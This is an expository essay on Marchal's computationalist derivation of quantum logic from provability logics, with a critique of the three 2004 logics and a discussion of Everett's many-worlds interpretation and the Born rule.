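The finite trees introduced earlier are enough to carry out the 2004 recipe by hand. An end world has no outgoing arrows. A next-to-last world has arrows only to end worlds. All other worlds are deep, and each has an arrow to at least one next-to-last world. As before, a letter that is true at one world is also true at every world it has an arrow to. ◇◇⊤ is true of a sound machine and holds only at deep worlds, so whatever is true at every deep world of every tree is also true of the machine.

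The smallest example with all three kinds of world is the earlier chain of a, b and c, where a is deep, b is next-to-last and c is an end world. If p is true at all three, the translations have these values at a, b and c, in that order:

| Formula | With [k] | With [o] | With [s] |
|---|---|---|---|
| g(p) | true, true, true | true, true, false | true, true, false |
| g(¬p) | false, false, false | false, true, false | false, false, false |
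| g(¬¬p) | true, true, true | false, true, false | true, true, false |

The general calculation shows why p and ¬¬p have the same truth value at the deep world a for the knower and for sensation, but not for the observer.

#### The knower: S4Grz1

The formula g(p) is [k]⟨k⟩p. Because [k] covers the present world and all those beyond it, g(p) is true only if, for every world from here on, p is true at that world or at one beyond it. An end world has nothing beyond it, so p must be true at every end world from here on. This is also sufficient, because every path leads to an end world. For g(¬p) to be true, g(p) must be false at every world from here on, including the end worlds, so p must be false at every end world.

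For a formula A of any length, g(A) is true at a world exactly when A is true by ordinary truth tables at every end world reachable from it, including the world itself if it is an end world. So the translation of every classical tautology is a theorem of S4Grz1.

The resulting logic contains only tautologies. If A is not a tautology, some row of its truth table makes it false. If the letters that are true in this row stand for 0 = 0 and the others for 0 = 1, both of which are Σ1 sentences, then A is false at every end world, so g(A) is false everywhere. The recipe therefore turns S4Grz1 into classical logic, where the distributive law holds.

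This is another form of a familiar construction, in which logicians embed classical logic in intuitionistic logic by putting a double negation in front of each letter. According to Almeida, the double negation leaves only the points of a model with nothing above them, which here are the end worlds. Since S4Grz corresponds to intuitionistic logic, Goldblatt's translation has the same effect on S4Grz1.

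Quantum negation cannot appear because the arrows run one way. Once g(C) is true at a world, it therefore stays true at every world the arrows lead to from there. If g(A) and g(C) are never true together, g(A) must be false at all of these worlds, which makes g(¬A) true wherever g(C) is true. The spin example violates this law of negation. Dalla Chiara and Giuntini draw a related distinction between "epistemic" logics, whose arrows can be chained together, and "similarity" logics, such as orthologic, whose arrows run both ways.

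Oddly, it also counts as certain in this sense that a sound machine is inconsistent. The sentence □⊥, which expresses the machine's inconsistency, is false of a sound machine but true at every end world, so [k]⟨k⟩□⊥ is true.

#### Sensation: X1*

[s]A is true under the same condition as [k]A, with the added requirement that the world not be an end world. Every g(A) is therefore false at end worlds. At a next-to-last world, g(p) is true exactly when p is true at at least one of the end worlds ahead. There, g(¬A) is true exactly when g(A) is false, because g(A) is false at all the end worlds ahead.

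Each next-to-last world therefore acts like a row of a truth table. At a deep world, g(A) is true exactly when A is true in the row for every next-to-last world ahead. Tautologies pass this test in every tree, and substituting 0 = 0 and 0 = 1 again excludes everything else. X1* therefore also gives classical logic, because adding consistency to the knower's box only moves the rows of the truth table from the last worlds to the next-to-last ones.

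#### The observer: Z1*

Unlike [k]A and [s]A, [o]A does not require A to be true at the present world. Marchal expected physics to come from this box more than from the other two, but it gives the worst result of the three.

1. At an end world, every g(A) is false, because the condition ◇⊤ fails there.
2. At a next-to-last world, every g(A) is true. For a letter, ⟨o⟩p is automatically true at the end worlds ahead, so [o]⟨o⟩p is true. For a negation, g(A) is false at those end worlds, so [o]¬g(A) is true. A conjunction is true because both parts are.
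3. At a deep world, every g(¬A) is false, because an arrow leads to a next-to-last world where g(A) is true.

Z1* therefore refutes every translated negation. This can also be shown without trees. If g(¬A) were true, the machine would prove ¬g(A). But the machine can prove that g(A) follows from ◇⊤ ∧ □□⊥, the description of a next-to-last world, so it would also prove □□⊥ → □⊥. By Löb's theorem it would then prove □⊥, which a sound machine cannot do because □⊥ is false.

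The rule that p implies ¬¬p fails whenever p is a true Σ1 sentence, because g(p) is then true, by the formula Marchal names after Schrödinger, while g(¬¬p) is false because it translates a negation. Even ¬(p ∧ ¬p), a theorem of orthologic, becomes false. The "arithmetical quantum logic" of Z1* contains no formulas, since negations are false, a letter fails when it stands for 0 = 1, and a conjunction could belong only if both its parts did.

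Logicians have studied quantum logics weaker than orthologic, so breaking one of orthologic's rules does not by itself disqualify Z1* as a quantum logic. But in Birkhoff and von Neumann's logic, "spin down" is the negation of "spin up", and an electron can be spin down with certainty. Under this translation, no negative result could ever be certain.

### Modularity, orthomodularity and Bell's inequality

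These calculations answer the questions Marchal left open in 2004, as long as we use Goldblatt's translation. The logics from S4Grz1 and X1* are classical, so they obey the modular and orthomodular laws and do not violate Bell's inequality.

For Z1* the questions lose most of their meaning. Every translated negation is false, and "or" is defined as a negation, so every translated disjunction is false too. The distributive law holds because its premise is always false. One version of the orthomodular law, that A ∧ ¬(A ∧ ¬(A ∧ B)) implies B, holds for the same reason. But the version given earlier fails, because p implies p but does not imply p ∨ (¬p ∧ p), which is a disjunction and therefore false. The two versions are equivalent in any ortholattice, so the fact that only one holds is another sign that Z1* does not produce an ortholattice.

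Marchal (2019) returned to Bell's inequality on the mailing list in a simple logical form: A ∧ B implies (A ∧ C) ∨ (B ∧ ¬C). This classical tautology fails in quantum logic. If A and B are both "x-up" and C is "y-up", it fails for the same reason as the distributive law. He expected his logics to violate it but had not been able to check, because the nested boxes made the problem "intractable on today's computer". He thought this difficulty was "not a bad sign", since quantum tautologies ought to be easy only for a quantum computer.

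The version he wrote down differs from Goldblatt's translation. It uses the classical "or" and puts an extra box in front of formulas that already begin with boxes. It also has B in one place where the inequality requires C. With that slip corrected, a short argument shows that the formula fails in Z1* and X1*. Let A, B and C all be true Σ1 sentences. The premise is then true. The first alternative would require the machine to prove a formula that includes ◇⊤, which it cannot do. The second would require it to prove the false statement that C is not certain.

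The inequality fails in both logics, but for reasons unrelated to quantum mechanics. The same kind of rendering would also make "A implies A or A" fail, because the machine can never prove a statement that includes its own consistency. The corrected formula fails in S4Grz1 for a different reason. If A and B are trivial truths, it reduces to "C or not C", which orthologic accepts. In S4Grz1, with a classical "or", this fails when C is true at some end worlds ahead and false at others.

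Bell experiments compare how often measurements on two separated particles agree. The three logics contain neither frequencies nor pairs of particles, so even if the logical formula did fail in them, that would reproduce only part of the experimental result.

### Replies open to Marchal

Marchal could choose a different translation. The simplest would put [o]⟨o⟩ in front of each letter and leave "and", "or" and "not" unchanged. This can't produce quantum logic, because replacing the letters of a tautology with other formulas always gives another tautology, so every classical law, including distributivity, would still hold. To get quantum logic, a translation would have to change the connectives, and Marchal would need to justify that change from comp. If he chose it because it gave quantum logic, the match with physics would no longer be evidence for comp.

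In a footnote to the 2004 paper, Marchal suggests an approach based on counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened, which are central to the Movie Graph Argument. Hardegree had shown that a quantum conditional, ¬A ∨ (A ∧ B), behaves like a counterfactual. The conditional is true in a quantum state if B would be certain after a measurement that found A. But Dalla Chiara and Giuntini show that this formula works as a conditional only where the orthomodular law holds. Marchal would need to derive that law before he could use the conditional, and the footnote does not explain how to derive it.

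He could also replace the three boxes with a graded family, which would need a separate test. Or he could add quantifiers such as "for every number", as he proposed in 2004 and again in his answer to Greindl. Quantifiers would make the logics far more expressive but would not repair these failures, because a logic with quantifiers still contains the formulas without them, and those formulas keep their current values under the same boxes and translation.

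The negative result applies to the recipe and does not refute comp. Comp could be true even if Marchal's boxes are a poor model of what a duplicated traveller can be certain of, or if Goldblatt's translation is the wrong way to read physics from them. But the 2004 paper offered these three logics as the first evidence for comp, and two of them are classical while the third has no usable negation.

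## Everett's many worlds as confirmation, and what a derivation of quantum mechanics would still need

Marchal also has evidence for comp that does not depend on the three logics. His duplicated traveller resembles the observer in Everett's version of quantum mechanics from the mid-1950s.

Textbook quantum mechanics has two rules for how a state changes. Between measurements, it changes deterministically, following the Schrödinger equation. During a measurement, it "collapses" at random to one of the possible outcomes, and the Born rule gives the probability of each. Everett kept the first rule and dropped the second. He treated observers and their instruments as physical systems that obey the Schrödinger equation like everything else.

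Prince (2015), in *Superpositions and Fungibility*, writes out a simple case. An electron with its spin up along the z direction is in an equal superposition of x-up and x-down. When an observer measures the spin along x, the equation turns the combined state into:

(1/√2) ( |x-up⟩ |observer sees up⟩ |surroundings record up⟩ + |x-down⟩ |observer sees down⟩ |surroundings record down⟩ )

Neither term contains an observer who sees both results. Each result is definite only relative to the observer's state in the same term, so Everett spoke of "relative states", a phrase Marchal prefers to "many worlds". Once the surroundings carry a record of the result, the terms, or branches, barely interfere with each other, a process physicists call decoherence. In a passage that a poster quoted in the thread *For John Clark*, Everett describes the complete theory as deterministic but probabilistic "on the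 subjective level".

### From the copied traveller to the branching observer

Marchal's argument begins with Everett's treatment of the observer. In a footnote to his 2004 paper, Marchal points out that Everett's theory can describe the observer as a machine that obeys physical laws. In *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, Aaronson reports a similar remark by Everett's biographer, Peter Byrne, that nobody could fully accept Everett's theory without first accepting that a mind is a computational process.

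A measurement leaves this machine in two states with different records, much as the scanner in Brussels leads to two travellers with different diaries. Even someone who knew the whole wave function could not predict which result they would see. Marchal concludes that quantum uncertainty is a special case of first-person indeterminacy. The comparison also explains why physicists in the same laboratory agree about their results. If a machine copies a group of people to both cities, those in Moscow will all agree that they are there and can bet with each other on the next duplication, so the uncertainty looks objective to them.

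Details finer than the substitution level make no difference to a person's mental state, so the Universal Dovetailer reaches that state in many histories that differ in those details. Marchal expects anyone who examines the world closely enough to find signs of these histories, and quantum mechanics seems to provide them. In Richard Feynman's formulation, for example, an electron's behaviour depends on all the paths it could take.

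Marchal thinks Everett should have gone further, because Everett assumes the wave function and the Schrödinger equation. Under comp, if these are correct, they must follow from the weights of all the dovetailer's histories, not only those that simulate a quantum wave. Crowell (2019) discussed this with him in *determinism and randomness in QM* on the Everything List, a mailing list where Marchal often defended his work. Marchal wrote that comp accounts for the apparent collapse much as Everett does, but "explains also where the wave comes from". He added that quantum mechanics may be used to test comp but not as a premise.

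Crowell replied that he could not see how quantum mechanics was Σ1 arithmetic viewed from the inside. Marchal answered that quantum logic can have a classical explanation, since the quantum formalism is itself classical mathematics. This shows that a theory with classical logic can describe quantum phenomena, but not that arithmetic produces them.

### What the resemblance confirms

In the same exchange, Marchal wrote that quantum physics confirms computationalism "up to now". Evidence confirms a hypothesis if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Everett published his theory in 1957 and Marchal's first paper on the subject appeared in 1988, so computationalism did not predict many histories in advance. A hypothesis can still gain support from known facts if it implies them without adjustment.

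Comp implies that a person's state occurs in many histories, but not that the person will notice. If nearly all the histories, by weight, followed Newton's mechanics down to the smallest detail, the world would look classical. To rule this out, Marchal would need to calculate the measure on the histories, which he has not done.

In the thread *Dualism via Quantum Mechanics* (2012), Marchal classified theories with a unique universe as "non computationalist". If he is right, discovering that there is only one universe would refute comp. But the evidence for many universes is quantum statistics, which some single-universe theories also predict. Clark (2025), in *Why even physicists still don’t understand quantum theory 100 years on*, reports the physicist Sean Carroll's view that no known experiment could distinguish Everett's theory from pilot-wave theory, in which particles always have definite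 positions and a wave guides them. A classical world might not have refuted comp either. If physicists had found Newton's laws at every scale they could examine, Marchal could have placed the substitution level at a finer scale, since nobody can know where it is.

One can also accept Everett and reject comp. Suppose consciousness depends on the biology of neurons and a digital replacement would not be conscious. Under the Schrödinger equation, the neurons would still end up in both branches, along with everything else, and the person would face the same uncertainty. Everett's theory therefore gives little reason to prefer comp to this view. If Byrne is right, comp is part of the case for Everett, and Marchal would be arguing in a circle if he used Everett as evidence for comp.

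Duplication also leaves out interference. In a two-slit experiment, electrons reach some points on the screen when either slit is open alone but never when both are open, because the two contributions cancel. The traveller's copies do not cancel, and if every history has a positive weight, adding more histories that lead to a point cannot make the total zero. Comp would have to explain why the weights behave like the squared magnitudes of amplitudes that can themselves be negative or complex.

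Comp explains randomness more successfully. In the thread *Randomness of quantum processes and computability* (2020), Alan Grayson asked whether the randomness of quantum processes, which makes them uncomputable, would disconfirm Marchal's theory. Marchal replied that comp reduces the randomness to something computable, and a short calculation supports him. If the traveller and all the copies go through the duplication n times, they will produce 2ⁿ diaries, one for each sequence of cities. Fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs are shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one diary in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself. Almost every copy therefore finds a sequence with no useful pattern, although the whole process is computable. Quantum randomness is thus no objection to comp, but any other theory that allows people to be copied can explain it equally well.

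Marchal also sees an intuitive link between the traveller's uncertainty and Gödel's incompleteness theorems. *Quantum Collapse and Computation in an Everett Multiverse* (Tamburini and Licata, 2024) similarly treats a measurement result as an undecidable proposition for an observer inside the universe. The two kinds of ignorance differ, however, because a sentence such as ◇⊤ is true even though a sound machine cannot prove it, while "I will see Moscow" has no single truth value before the duplication.

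Entangled particles are harder to explain. If two experimenters far apart measure the spins of a suitably prepared pair in the same direction, they always get opposite results. Bruce Kellett, who often criticised Everett on the list, rightly objected in *Superdeterminism in comics* (2019) that such correlations appear in every branch, so ignorance about one's own branch cannot explain them. Everett's explanation relies on the wave function, which has no term in which both results are up. Comp will have a comparable explanation only if someone derives the wave function from it.

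### A measurement with probabilities of one third and two thirds

The main difficulty does not appear in examples where both results have probability ½. Suppose an electron's spin is up along the vertical and a physicist measures it along an axis tilted by 70.5 degrees. For a tilt of θ, the Born rule gives "up" a probability of cos²(θ/2), so here the probabilities are 2/3 for up and 1/3 for down. But there are still only two outcomes, and if we treated them like Washington and Moscow, each would get ½.

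Repeating the measurement on 300 electrons produces a branch for each of the 2³⁰⁰ possible sequences of results. If we count these branches equally, only about four in a billion contain 200 or more ups. Sequences with between 184 and 216 ups carry over 95 percent of the total weight if we weight branches by squared amplitude instead. Physicists see about 200 ups, so comp needs weights that agree with the Born rule.

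Marchal does not have to accept ½ in this case, because he based that figure on the symmetry between the two cities, which the unequal amplitudes break. But comp has to explain the inequality without assuming amplitudes. One way would be to make more copies, one in Washington and two in Moscow. If the two in Moscow have exactly the same experiences, it is unclear whether to count them as two, which gives Moscow a probability of 2/3, or as one, which gives ½. Marchal's rule for grouping equivalent histories would have to settle this, but he has not defined that rule. It would also have to make the weights follow cos²(θ/2) at every tilt of the magnet.

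Everett's followers have their own version of this problem and still disagree about it. In *Against Many Worlds*, Adlam and Barandes (2026) argue that it has no solution. They point out that the number of branches is not well defined and that the most natural way of counting them gives the wrong probabilities. They also ask what the probabilities are probabilities of. If 43 of the 100 marbles in a jar are red, 43 percent is only a fraction. It becomes a probability when someone picks a marble by a process that ignores colour. In Everett's theory nothing picks a branch, because all of them occur.

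Adlam and Barandes consider three ways to obtain the Born rule:

- Someone could add it as an axiom. But branches emerge from the wave function, so their properties must follow from the existing axioms. *Unified Quantum Dynamics* (2025) makes a similar complaint.
- Someone could deduce it. But a conclusion about probability needs a premise about probability.
- Someone could infer it from past observations. But induction assumes that nature is uniform, and almost every conceivable pattern occurs in some branch.

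Their point about picking also applies to Marchal's traveller, who arrives in both cities. Meeker (2020), in *Probability in Everettian QM*, noticed that Carroll and the philosopher David Albert were using the same thought experiments as Marchal and his most persistent critic, John Clark. Clark denies that "Which city will you see?" has a single answer when both copies are you. Marchal replies that each copy's diary names only one city and that the traveller can still place bets. This reply makes the uncertainty intelligible, but a traveller who bets on behalf of two future selves must already have decided how much each one counts.

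Defenders of Everett have several answers. Saunders, in *Finite frequentism explains quantum probability*, counts microstates of equal size in the wave function, as Ludwig Boltzmann counted the microscopic states of a gas. In the spin example, twice as many microstates would contain "up" as "down". Kellett (2025), in *The trouble with Everettian accounts of probability*, disputes Saunders's case for Everett. The review *The Quantum Measurement Problem* (2025) describes Short's derivation from three axioms: probability depends only on the present state, only branches with non-zero amplitude count, and probability cannot flow between non-interacting branches. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) discusses a rule that ties rational belief in an outcome to the total "measure of existence" of the worlds where it happens.

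Lazarovici (2023), in *How Everett Solved the Probability Problem in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, credits Everett himself with solving the probability problem. Everett argued that squared amplitude is the only measure on branches that satisfies a natural additivity condition. Marchal also finds Everett's argument more convincing than the later ones. Mallah (2008), in *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation*, considers all the derivations existing at the time unsatisfactory and recommends a computationalist approach instead.

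Marchal's problem is harder than Everett's because Everett's defenders can start from the amplitudes in the wave function, while anyone working from comp must first derive them.

The missing weights also undermine the claim of confirmation. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) argues that in Everett's theory, every improbable anomaly would be "evidentially cheap" if weights did not matter. The dovetailer runs every program, so its run is certain to include histories that look quantum, but also histories in which a falling pen turns into a white rabbit. Everett's theory has deviant histories too, such as the branches Franklin discusses whose statistics radically disagree with the Born rule, but the squared amplitudes at least give them a very small total weight.

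Standish's weights, which favour shorter programs, might make lawless histories rare. A program that simulates falling pens with one exception is longer because it must also specify the exception. But a dovetailer is a short program, and its run contains all the exceptions. Comp therefore also needs a rule for weighting the histories within a single run.

### From a quantum logic to quantum mechanics

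Marchal hopes to find the weights through logic. His three logics fail the test with Goldblatt's translation, but if a better translation produced a suitable quantum logic, much of quantum mechanics could follow from it by existing theorems.

The first requirement is a Hilbert space, for which the orthomodular law is not enough. Constantin Piron showed in the 1960s that the propositions of an orthomodular lattice correspond to the closed subspaces of a generalised vector space if they meet further conditions:

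- Every collection of propositions, even an infinite one, has an "and" and an "or".
- Every proposition is an "or" of minimal ones, which play the part of single quantum states.
- Joining a minimal proposition to another with "or" adds the smallest possible step.
- Only the two trivial propositions are compatible with all the others.
- The space has at least four dimensions.

S4Grz1 and X1* could not meet the fourth condition even if they met the rest, because all propositions are compatible in classical logic. Piron's theorem also does not determine which kind of numbers the space uses. In 1995 Maria Pia Solèr proved that if the space contains an infinite sequence of mutually perpendicular vectors of equal length, it must be a Hilbert space over the real numbers, the complex numbers or the quaternions, which extend the complex numbers. Standard quantum mechanics uses complex numbers, so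 a derivation would need another argument to select them.

Given a Hilbert space, Andrew Gleason's 1957 theorem would supply the formula for probabilities. The theorem covers any assignment of probabilities to closed subspaces in which the whole space has probability one and the probabilities of perpendicular subspaces add up. Gleason proved that in three or more dimensions every such assignment comes from some quantum state by the Born rule. Marchal thinks it plausible that a similar theorem will hold for his arithmetical quantum logic.

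The theorem fails in two dimensions. The Born probability of "up", cos²(θ/2), equals (1 + cos θ)/2. If we replace it with (1 + cos³ θ)/2, the probabilities of "up" and "down" still sum to one. At a tilt of 70.5 degrees, cos θ is 1/3, so this false rule gives "up" a probability of 14/27 instead of 2/3.

Gleason also assumed that the probability of a result does not depend on which other results the same measurement could have given. Randall (2014) calls this the theorem's one unjustified assumption but considers it harmless in an algorithmic theory of physics. Randall (2016), in *Quantum Probability as an Application of Data Compression Principles*, adds that any basis-independent measure must follow squared amplitudes, and that this conflicts with counting observers, outcomes or worlds. If comp leads to a Hilbert space, counting copies of the traveller will therefore give the right probabilities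 only where the numbers of copies happen to follow squared amplitudes.

Neither Solèr's theorem nor Gleason's deals with time. If states change continuously and reversibly in a way that preserves probabilities, theorems by Eugene Wigner and Marshall Stone give the general form of the Schrödinger equation. To use it, physicists still need a Hamiltonian, the operator that determines how a particular system changes. Marchal's logics do not provide one. He finds a kind of subjective time in S4Grz, the knower's logic, but he describes it as irreversible.

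Space is also missing from the derivation. In a footnote, Marchal suggests that two atomic propositions are close if they are not perpendicular, and that space-time could emerge from this closeness. But to define "perpendicular" he would need the quantum negation that his three logics lack.

In an exchange that Standish (2013) quotes, Marchal also describes an infinite family of boxes that repeat □ several times and add a consistency condition, which makes the quantum logic "graded". He hoped to use them to reach a Temperley–Lieb algebra, and through it a three-dimensional quantum space. These algebras, which originated in statistical physics, have generators e₁, e₂ and so on that satisfy eᵢ² = δeᵢ, where δ is a fixed number. In addition, eᵢeⱼeᵢ = eᵢ when i and j differ by 1, and eᵢeⱼ = eⱼeᵢ when they differ by more than 1.

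Mathematicians draw the elements of these algebras as strands that do not cross, and Vaughan Jones used the algebras to tell knots apart. This may be why Marchal associated them with three dimensions, since a loop of string can stay knotted in three dimensions but can always be untied in four. He gave no derivation in the exchange and wrote that the mathematics became too complex.

The graded boxes fail with Goldblatt's translation for the same reason as the observer's box, which is the simplest of them. A graded box has the form □ⁿA ∧ ◇ᵐ⊤, where the exponents indicate repetition and are at least 1. Every translated formula is true at worlds whose longest outgoing path has from m to m + n − 1 steps, just as it is at the next-to-last worlds for the observer's box. Every translated negation is therefore false at worlds with longer paths, so no graded box gives a usable negation.

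Standish replied to Marchal that the quantum logics put him on "stronger ground" than his account of sensations did, but were "still quite speculative", and that much remained to be done. Standish's book *Theory of Nothing* (2006) takes a different route to quantum mechanics. He starts with observers who repeatedly select from sets of possibilities and adds assumptions about time and probability. These assumptions, not provability logic, lead him to a Hilbert space, the Born rule and the general form of the Schrödinger equation.

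Müller's *Law without law* (2020) also starts from the observer. Its single postulate is that universal induction determines the chances of what an observer will see next. Universal induction is a method of prediction that favours continuations which short programs can generate. Müller proves that, in the long run, it will appear to observers as if they lived in an external world with simple, computable, probabilistic laws. This gives him an answer to the problem of lawless histories, but his postulate assumes a preference for simplicity, which Marchal would have to derive from comp. Müller suggests that his theory might also explain why quantum systems violate Bell's inequality without allowing faster-than-light signals. In *Algorithmic Idealism*, he describes it as a separate theory motivated by quantum mechanics, not an interpretation of quantum mechanics.
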